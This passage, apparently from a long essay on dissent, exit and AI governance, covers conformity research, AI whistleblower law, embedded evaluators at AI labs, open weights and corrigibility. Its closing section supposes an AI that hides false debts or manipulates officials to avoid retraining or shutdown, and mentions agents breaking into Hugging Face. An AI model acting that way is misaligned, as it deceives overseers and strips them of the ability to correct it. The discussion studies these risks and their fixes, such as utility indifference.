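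Now suppose that on half of all questions the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time. Each voter is as accurate as before, but the majority is now right only 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79 percent of the time, about as often as 15 independent voters would be. Adding more voters could not raise this above 80 percent.

People who hide their doubts and go along with the group make it less accurate, even if their private opinions are no better than anyone else's.

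Unlike voters, who answer once, researchers keep gathering evidence, and what they believe now affects what they test next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. In his model, each scientist chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. In some runs all the scientists are linked to each other, and in others they form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours.

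The fully linked groups settled faster, but more often on the worse method. Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one 50 percent. A doctor who tries the new one on ten patients has about a one in six chance of curing four or fewer. If every other doctor hears of that result at once, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show the result was bad luck. In a ring, doctors further away haven't heard yet and keep testing the new treatment.

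Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the study's method couldn't detect the relevant species. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the hypothesis in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse networks have an advantage only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. Scientists connected in a ring also take longer to abandon a bad idea, so the advantage of sparse networks doesn't mean that scientists should generally talk less. Still, Törnberg sees a similar danger for AI agents, because they exchange information so fast that early mistakes can spread before anyone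 checks them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Experiments on dissenters

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. People answering alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. When Asch put each participant in a group of actors who unanimously gave the same wrong answer on most rounds, participants went along with the error on about 37 percent of those rounds. A Swiss replication published in 2023 found a rate of 33 percent.

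When Asch told one actor to answer correctly, participants made a quarter as many errors as when the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the lone dissenter gave an answer even further off than the majority's. When an ally switched to the majority halfway through, the errors came back. An organisation that drives out its one persistent objector may therefore silence several people who would have spoken up after hearing that objector.

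Judging lines requires no discussion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied decisions in which the group has all the facts but no member does. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member's information pointed to a weaker candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. Such a case might look like this:

| | Everyone knows | Each member also knows | All the facts together |
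|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 weaknesses | 2 different strengths | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths | 2 different weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Each member of a group prefers candidate B, and a quick vote would confirm that choice. In the experiment, groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member started out wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly. They did better still if one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

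Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed led others in their group to produce more and better ideas than people assigned to play devil's advocate did. The role-players were less effective even when the group knew that they privately believed what they were arguing. Mill had expected something like this, since he wanted people to hear arguments from those who "actually believe them". But the study measured the ideas people produced, not whether their decisions were correct, and the groups were strangers in a laboratory. In an office where everyone already agrees, a manager may still do much better to appoint a critic than to have none.

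### Minority opinions, oppositions and newspapers

Courts can preserve dissent by publishing it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. His opinion changed nothing at the time, but Thurgood Marshall later drew on it while fighting school segregation, which the court unanimously rejected in 1954. Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt had no such use because the tribunal didn't publish them.

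Publishing a dissent exposes the dissenter to retaliation. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment without dissents. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms, so if dissents were published, a government could refuse to reappoint a judge who had voted against it. A long, non-renewable term would be better than secrecy because it would protect the judges and let the public read their dissents.

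In parliaments, the opposition has a strong motive to look for the government's mistakes but has no civil service to help it. Britain has given opposition parties public money for parliamentary work since 1975, and by convention an opposition member chairs the committee that examines public spending. But the majority controls the budget, so it can cut this money. In 2015 the British government proposed cutting it by 19 percent, but dropped a cut of that size after protests. The funding would be safer if it were set by a formula that could not be changed without opposition votes.

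A free press can reach voters when every official channel has failed. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. During China's famine of 1958–61, which killed tens of millions, local officials exaggerated harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. Free countries differ from unfree ones in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found better evidence by comparing states within India. States where more people read newspapers increased food distribution more after harvests failed.

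### What AI company staff may report

Journalists, courts and opposition parties depend on insiders to tell them what an institution is doing. This is especially true of AI companies, whose most capable systems may run internally for months before outsiders see them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of SB 53, and dangers that they have reasonable cause to believe are specific and substantial and could lead to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules do not cover engineers who train models but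 have no safety duties, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced that May by Charles Grassley and five senators from both parties, would protect people who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter staff from speaking out.

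Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. A person may go to the press if the authorities don't act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, and an AI system could be dangerous without breaking any rule yet.

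A recent dispute shows another gap. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. They came from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni gave a similar account. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns and says that all three violated its policies on sensitive information more than once.

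Outsiders can't tell who is right. But SB 53 might not have protected conversations with outside evaluators anyway, because the recipients it lists for reports are the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Legislators could add evaluators who meet security requirements. They could also require companies to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who works with evaluators, so that a court would have something to examine. A few researchers have instead resigned and spoken publicly, but colleagues find it harder to follow up on a warning from someone who has left.

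### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can disagree with a company more safely than its employees can, because their careers don't depend on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with about the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

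The terms of embedded evaluation pilots differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's.

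| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anything in agreed categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Publish without a veto, and disclose whether redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; statements by staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Explain how the limits affect its conclusions |
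| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Disclose the effect on its conclusions, and send the full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

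The right to redact has already affected how much evidence readers can see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an exercise with four AI companies, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text. By contrast, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

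A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about redactions in a report on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. That speedup affects how long people have left to correct mistakes. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that METR had found models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that Anthropic broadly agreed. But the company would not give the committee the unredacted report, because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

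Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous, but it doesn't explain why no public body should see the evidence. Legislators routinely read military secrets in closed sessions, and a government institute with security-cleared staff could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the full findings to a board committee, but that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

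Apollo's terms also leave it relying on OpenAI staff to report problems, and the October firings may have made them less willing to do so. If a researcher tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. The researcher has to decide whether to take a personal risk to disclose something that may never be published. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, which gives readers a reason to ask more.

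All of this is voluntary, so either company could end it when the current agreements run out. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Access guaranteed by law, with an outside arbiter for disputed redactions, would be worth more than better terms that a company can withdraw.

### Could AI make everyone think alike?

Legal protection for dissent is of little use if nobody disagrees. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest how AI might lead to that. Language models learn beliefs from people's writing, repeat them to users, and then train on new writing influenced by those answers. Each round makes the beliefs look better supported, though nobody has learned anything new.

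Suppose 60 people in 100 believe something and a chatbot trained on their writing repeats it. If a tenth of the remaining doubters adopt the belief between each version of the model and the next, 86 people will believe it after ten versions. The training data will then contain far more agreement than it did at the start, although the evidence for the belief is the same. This is the newspaper problem from the jury theorem, with the added problem that the chatbot learns from people it has already influenced.

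Qiu and colleagues modeled the loop mathematically and looked for signs of it in real use. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what people discussed with GPT models after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. A drop in diversity also doesn't show that people came to believe anything false. The result is a good reason to keep measuring, but it isn't yet evidence of lock-in.

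Someone might also deliberately use AI to change opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

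Covert persuasion has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks with this chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. People can decline an open argument, so the larger figure probably overstates what a company or government could achieve with unwilling users. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world.

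The experiment is reassuring about hidden arguments on one policy over two months, but it didn't test a slant that continues for years across many subjects, or a chatbot that leaves facts out. A one-point shift can also decide a close election if a widely used chatbot pushes everyone the same way. Regulators could watch for slants and omissions by regularly asking the main chatbots the same questions and publishing how the answers change.

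### Falsehood and obstruction

The same protections also cover people who are wrong, and some who are lying. Tobacco companies sustained doubt about the harms of smoking for decades after the evidence was strong, and they didn't always need to invent anything to do it. James Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner extended the network models to include a propagandist who passes on only genuine studies that, by chance, support the wrong conclusion. They showed that this can keep policymakers in error even while the scientists reach the truth. Dissent can also waste time, and AI makes it easy to produce thousands of plausible objections to a safety rule or a building permit.

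Mill accepted some limits on speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to write that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the police may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Laws against fraud and incitement draw similar lines today. A general ban on falsehood is much more dangerous, because somebody has to decide what is false, and the officials running Robodebt would have said their critics' claims were false.

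Obstruction is easier to deal with, because people can have a right to speak without having the power to delay. A dissenter can be entitled to a written answer by a fixed date while the work continues. Pausing the work should require a separate decision by a body with the authority to do so. Törnberg proposes that a journal for AI researchers charge for submissions in credits that the AIs' operators earn by reviewing other work. A similar charge could discourage mass-produced objections. It would have to exempt ordinary people, since someone who complains only once in their life may be right.

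Most warnings will probably turn out to be mistaken. If one in 20 is correct, and catching a real error saves 50 times the resources needed to check a warning, then checking saves on average 2.5 times the resources it uses. It stops being worthwhile when fewer than one in 50 is correct. A company that protected only the staff whose warnings proved right would hear very few warnings, since people rarely know in advance whether they are right. SB 53 therefore protects employees who had reasonable cause for concern, even if the danger turns out not to exist.

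## The right and the means to leave

People whose warnings have no effect can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this choice in a 1970 book about declining firms, organisations and states. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) describes two active responses to discontent. Voice means complaining while remaining a member or customer, and exit means taking one's business elsewhere.

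Exit clearly signals a problem but doesn't explain it. A restaurant owner who loses a third of the customers may not know why, while a single complaint about cold soup shows what to fix. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's theory, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to complain instead.

Exit leads an organisation to fix its problems only if it hurts the people in charge and they notice in time. Hirschman thought an organisation did best with a mix of alert and slower members. The alert ones warn managers by leaving early, while the slower ones keep paying, which gives managers time to recover.

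### Towns that compete for residents

Charles Tiebout, one of the three scholars who introduced polycentric governance, had already applied the idea of exit to local government in "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956). Economists believed that people would understate how much they valued public services to avoid paying for them. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family willing to pay high taxes for good schools moves to a town that has both.

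Tiebout listed the conditions under which people can get the services they want by moving between towns. People must be able to move freely and know what each town offers. There must be many towns, and jobs must not restrict the choice, so he imagined residents living on dividends. One town's services must not help or harm its neighbours. He also assumed that each town has a best size and that towns below it try to attract people.

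No real country meets these conditions. Hirschman pointed out that differences in income and wealth make it much easier for some people to "vote with their feet". He blamed this unequal access to exit, made worse by racial discrimination, for the partial ruin of big American cities. A mayor may still fear losing residents even if most of them can't move, but will then mainly try to please the people who can.

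### Who leaves first

Rulers have sometimes had to treat people better because owners could move their wealth abroad. In the 17th and 18th centuries, trade and finance created fortunes in bills of exchange, company shares and ships, which were far easier to move than land. Montesquieu thought this had forced rulers to govern more wisely, since merchants would leave if a king seized their property.

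Exit can also remove the people who would have argued for change. Suppose 40 of an organisation's 100 members want a reform, so they need 11 more votes for a majority. If 25 of them leave, the other 15 need 23 more votes, even though the organisation is smaller. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, gives Nigeria's railways and public schools as cases in which the most quality-conscious customers left, which fatally weakened voice. The railways lost freight to lorries, but public money covered the losses, so managers had little reason to improve the service.

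Governments can use this deliberately, as many Latin American rulers did when they encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Promotion can have a similar effect. Hirschman mentions Tokugawa Japan, where upper-class families adopted promising children from lower classes. Taking in a talented few may make the rest easier to dominate.

East Germany shows that exit can either weaken protest or strengthen it. Around three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in later decades it expelled some dissidents and let West Germany buy the freedom of others. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans fled in large numbers. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted "we want out", while others answered "we're staying here" and demanded reform. Hirschman's later essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* concludes that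 flight and protest, which had mostly been alternatives under the regime, together brought it down.

Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German districts and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, then fell. People seem to have taken the early departures as a sign that others were unhappy too, but very heavy emigration broke up the groups of friends and colleagues who would have protested together.

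### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested and that his announcement received more than 115 million views. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior researchers still at Anthropic then publicly confirmed parts of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's exit led to more voice inside the company, as exit had at first in East Germany.

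Safety staff also left. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is going. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had quit by early October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. In Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson blames the company's culture.

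On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He is also recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit AI developer, so staff who leave could work there.

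The writer Scott Alexander disagrees with asking everyone at AI companies to quit. He thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without one, he argues, survival may depend on the companies that take alignment most seriously, and a campaign to make their staff quit would weaken those companies. His second choice, in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is for those companies to arrange a pause among themselves.

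Mowshowitz answers that resignations with public warnings plainly do raise the alarm, and probably help even without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026) raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that a company that speeds up because it considers itself the responsible one is following a rule that every rival could also follow, which leads to a faster race.

Alexander describes the same loss as Hirschman, and it is a real danger for a small safety team. But it doesn't apply equally to every job. Someone who improves a model's abilities, like Coxon, adds to the race by staying, while someone who can stop an unsafe release may be replaced by someone less stubborn. It also matters where people go. Benton can still use expert knowledge at METR, which has staff inside Anthropic's offices. Newspapers, though, are unlikely to give a tenth resignation as much attention as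 the first.

Companies can make it easier or harder for employees to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. The company dropped these terms after they became public. A fairer contract would vest shares every month, so that nobody would have to give up a year's worth to speak freely.

### Should a constitution let regions secede?

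A region that secedes takes its territory with it, unlike residents who emigrate and leave their homes behind. In "Constitutionalism and Secession" (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that constitutions should not include a right to secede. With such a right, a rich region's leaders could demand almost everything the rest of the country gains from the region's taxes in return for staying, even if leaving would hurt their own people. If every dispute might end in secession, politicians will threaten it over ordinary matters and have less reason to compromise. Sunstein still accepted that secession is sometimes morally justified.

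The philosopher Daniel Weinstock replied in "Constitutionalizing the Right to Secede" (2001) that leaving the right out of a constitution does not make secessionist movements go away, and leaves no agreed way to settle their demands. He compared a secession clause to divorce law, which can require waiting periods and fair terms without forbidding divorce. Wayne Norman, another defender of such clauses, also expected demanding procedures to discourage empty threats. If two thirds of a region's voters must approve secession, a leader with only 40 percent support can't easily frighten the central government.

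The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a group has a right to secede unilaterally only as a remedy for serious and persistent injustice, such as massive human rights violations, unjust annexation or a state's repeated breach of an agreement on self-government. A rich region that merely wants to stop sharing its taxes would have no such right. But somebody has to judge whether the injustice occurred, and a government that massacres its citizens is unlikely to admit that they have a right to secede.

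### Four clauses

Several constitutions and one major treaty already contain a right to leave.

| Clause | What leaving requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50, Treaty on European Union | A decision under the state's own constitution, then formal notice. Membership ends after two years unless an agreement takes effect on another date or all states extend the deadline. | Britain voted 52 to 48 percent to leave in 2016, gave notice in 2017 and left in January 2020. |
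| Article 39, Ethiopia's constitution | Two thirds of the legislature of the "nation, nationality or people" concerned, then a simple majority in a referendum that the federal government must hold within three years | No group has seceded under it. |
| Article 4, Liechtenstein's constitution | A majority of a commune's voters to begin, then a law or treaty to settle the terms, with a second vote if there is a treaty | No commune has used it. |
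| Section 113, constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis | Two thirds of the elected members of the Nevis assembly, then two thirds of the votes in a referendum | In 1998, about 62 percent voted for independence, so Nevis stayed. |

Article 50 let Britain leave peacefully, but its deadline gave the remaining states an advantage. Without an extension, Britain would have left with no deal after two years, and each of its three extensions needed the consent of all 27 other members. British voters also had to choose in 2016, before anyone knew the terms. A second vote like Liechtenstein's would have let them confirm or reject an actual treaty.

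Brexit also gives some support to Sunstein's worry. Before the referendum, Prime Minister David Cameron used the possibility of leaving to obtain concessions on migrants' benefits, though they were modest and lapsed when Britain voted to leave. A decision to leave also becomes harder to reverse once it takes effect. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Britain could cancel its notice of withdrawal without the other members' consent, but a state that has left can rejoin only if every member agrees.

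Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution words the right to secede most generously, but its guarantee is the least convincing. The right is "unconditional", yet the federal government has to organise the referendum. When the Tigray region held an election in September 2020 against federal orders, the dispute grew into a two-year war that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Tigray had not invoked Article 39, so the war did not test the clause directly, but it suggests that a region trying to secede might also face war.

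The vote in Nevis is better evidence for Weinstock's view, because secessionists lost under a rule written in advance and nobody went to war. But a clear majority wanted to leave and couldn't. Since secession is hard to undo, a high threshold makes sense where people can still correct their government by voting, but much less sense after a government has abolished elections.

A clause could therefore normally require a two-thirds majority in two votes, the second held after negotiators have settled the terms. A simple majority would be enough if the central government missed a constitutional election date by more than, say, six months. A missed date is easier to verify than injustice, so this would provide part of Buchanan's remedy without requiring the government to admit wrongdoing. It would not help a minority persecuted by an elected majority, and it could not stop an army.

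### A right without the means

The right to leave is worth little unless people have somewhere to go, can take their belongings with them and can't be stopped by their ruler. Someone may meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Heins (2020) observes that refugees, including scholars and writers, find it increasingly hard to leave their countries and reach a safe haven. Hirschman writes that even the American frontier, long a symbol of escape, may have been "more myth than reality" for many people in the eastern states. Poor workers had little money for land, tools and the journey.

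Rulers can also keep people from leaving by withholding or threatening things those people value. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants a fee, supposedly to recover the cost of their schooling. Other governments refuse passports or punish the relatives of those who leave. AI could make such controls cheaper by monitoring borders and payments and identifying people who seem to be preparing to leave.

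Exit provides little protection against a capable actor, because people who separate to escape one ruler may be too weak to resist the next. Hirschman describes forest bands in Central Africa and Brazil whose members could settle quarrels by joining or founding another band. These societies had no centralised state and could not resist the centralised states that later confronted them.

The pressure that exit puts on rulers also depends on whether they need the people who leave. East Germany built a wall because it was losing doctors and engineers. A government whose AI systems do that work might be glad to see its critics go. Leaving might still save individuals, but it would no longer put much pressure on those in power.

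### Leaving an AI supplier

An organisation that uses AI faces the same problems on a smaller scale. A hospital may have a contractual right to change supplier but be unable to do so because its records, instructions and staff routines all fit one company's model.

Data portability helps with the first of these. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has let people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave a company. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, caps the notice period for switching cloud providers at two months and bans switching charges from January 2027.

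Exported files don't include everything a customer needs to switch suppliers. A benefits agency may have spent years learning where one model makes mistakes and writing tests to catch them. It could lose much of this knowledge by switching, or find that the tests miss the new model's errors. The agency could find out whether it is able to leave by running a week of old cases through another supplier's model each year.

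A downloadable, or open-weight, model offers a stronger exit because the developer can't take it back. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without the developer's permission. But they need the hardware to do so. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which takes at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would take many such groups of chips.

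National computing capacity and open weights therefore work best together. A government with data centres but no model still depends on a foreign developer, and one with a downloaded model but no data centres depends on a foreign cloud company to run it. Even a government with both may fall behind as better models come out, so the combination is more useful as a fallback for essential services than as a complete replacement for foreign providers.

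### A model that nobody can recall

Open weights are dangerous for the same reason they offer a good way to leave. Bengio's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* credits open-weight models with helping safety research and sharing power. It also warns that once such models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep them from bad actors, who can delete the safety code or retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

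Suppose a model could help someone cause a disaster, and each group that downloads it has one chance in 10,000 of doing so. If 1,000 groups download it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. If 10,000 do, it is about 63 percent. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user, but it can cut off a political opponent just as easily.

Vitalik Buterin sympathises with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and observes that people who expect AI to be a revolution like industrialisation will naturally want everyone to share it. It is reasonable to fear that a few companies could decide who gets advanced AI, but this does not justify releasing every model, because publication is irreversible and waiting therefore has value. Developers can publish an older model after several months of use have shown what people can do with it, and keep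 a newer one closed until they know more.

If even an older model is too dangerous to publish, a developer could deposit the weights with two or three independent institutions. These would run the model for existing customers if the developer failed or cut them off for political reasons. A hospital, for example, could keep using the model without the weights being released to everyone. However, thieves would have more places to steal the weights from, and a government that controlled all the institutions could stop them from serving customers.

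### Space as an exit and as a land grab

People who couldn't find freedom on Earth might look for it in space. Distance would make them hard to rule from home, and several societies could try different ways of living. But early settlers would struggle to leave again. A colony with one air supply and no spare ship could be much harder to escape than East Germany was. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that whoever controls a settlement's oxygen could have extraordinary power over its inhabitants.

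Settlers would also claim resources, and the first claims might last. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use this energy to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Forethought also suggests that other star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever got them first could keep them indefinitely. Allocating them by "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful group at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

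This could happen soon after AI begins to speed up industry. The same essay estimates that the sun's total output over minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. The estimate assumes technology that doesn't exist yet, but if negotiations wait for proof that it works, they will start only after somebody is ready to launch.

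The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but leaves it unclear which private uses of resources are allowed. Forethought proposes delaying large claims, for example by requiring international approval before anyone takes resources or travels beyond the solar system, with an exception for verified science. The rule could be temporary or take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

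A delay would keep some people from an exit they want, so it should restrict ownership and large-scale extraction more than small settlements. The trigger also needs care, because if the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 percent of Earth's economy to more than 100 percent in seven years. Governments would have to agree on the rules and the means of enforcing them before the trigger is reached, while they don't know which of them would win a race for the claims.

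## AI systems built to accept correction

As AI takes over more work, voting out a government, letting a law expire or changing supplier will achieve little unless the AI systems carrying out the old policy accept the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though its goals may give it reasons to resist.

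### Why a system with a goal might resist

An AI system can resist change even without a survival instinct, because the change may conflict with its current goal. Suppose a government gives an AI the goal of recovering as much money as possible from people on benefits, then discovers that many of the debts are false. Officials want to retrain it to pursue only lawful debts. The AI expects to collect A$100 million if nobody changes it and A$60 million if they do, so retraining would mean a loss of A$40 million under its current goal. That gives it a reason to hide the false debts or persuade officials that they are genuine. It would have the same reason even if it worked out what the officials really wanted, because its goal is what they wrote. Shutdown would be even worse under that goal, because the AI would then collect nothing.

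Soares and colleagues expect almost any system that maximises a fixed goal to have this incentive. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later tried to show mathematically when it would arise. They assumed that training determines an AI's behaviour only in situations it has encountered, and that the AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those sets favour continuing.

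Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the second assumption is implausible. An AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. Thorstad adds that an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, much as Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also itself a sign that continuing may be harmful, Thorstad argues. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values it has.

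These objections are right that the theorems don't show that any actual system will resist correction. But people most need to be able to correct an AI when its training went badly, and in that case they can't count on it to respect their wishes.

### Four requirements and a failed proposal

Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
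- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other systems.

Soares and colleagues would rather get this behaviour by building a system that has no reason to mislead people than by the obvious approach of penalising deception and tampering. They think a system with such a penalty would still look for a way to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

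One small part of the problem is designing a button that reliably makes the system shut down. Suppose the system expects 10 points from its ordinary work and gets 4 for shutting down when someone presses the button. It would give up some of its work to prevent a press. If it got 15 for shutting down, it would have an incentive to get the button pressed, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the number of points the system expects from its work changes.

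Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the value of ordinary work and U_S the value of shutting down properly. The system then maximises:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does, where f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

The term f adds the value the system would have expected without a button press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The system therefore expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any ordinary value to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button.

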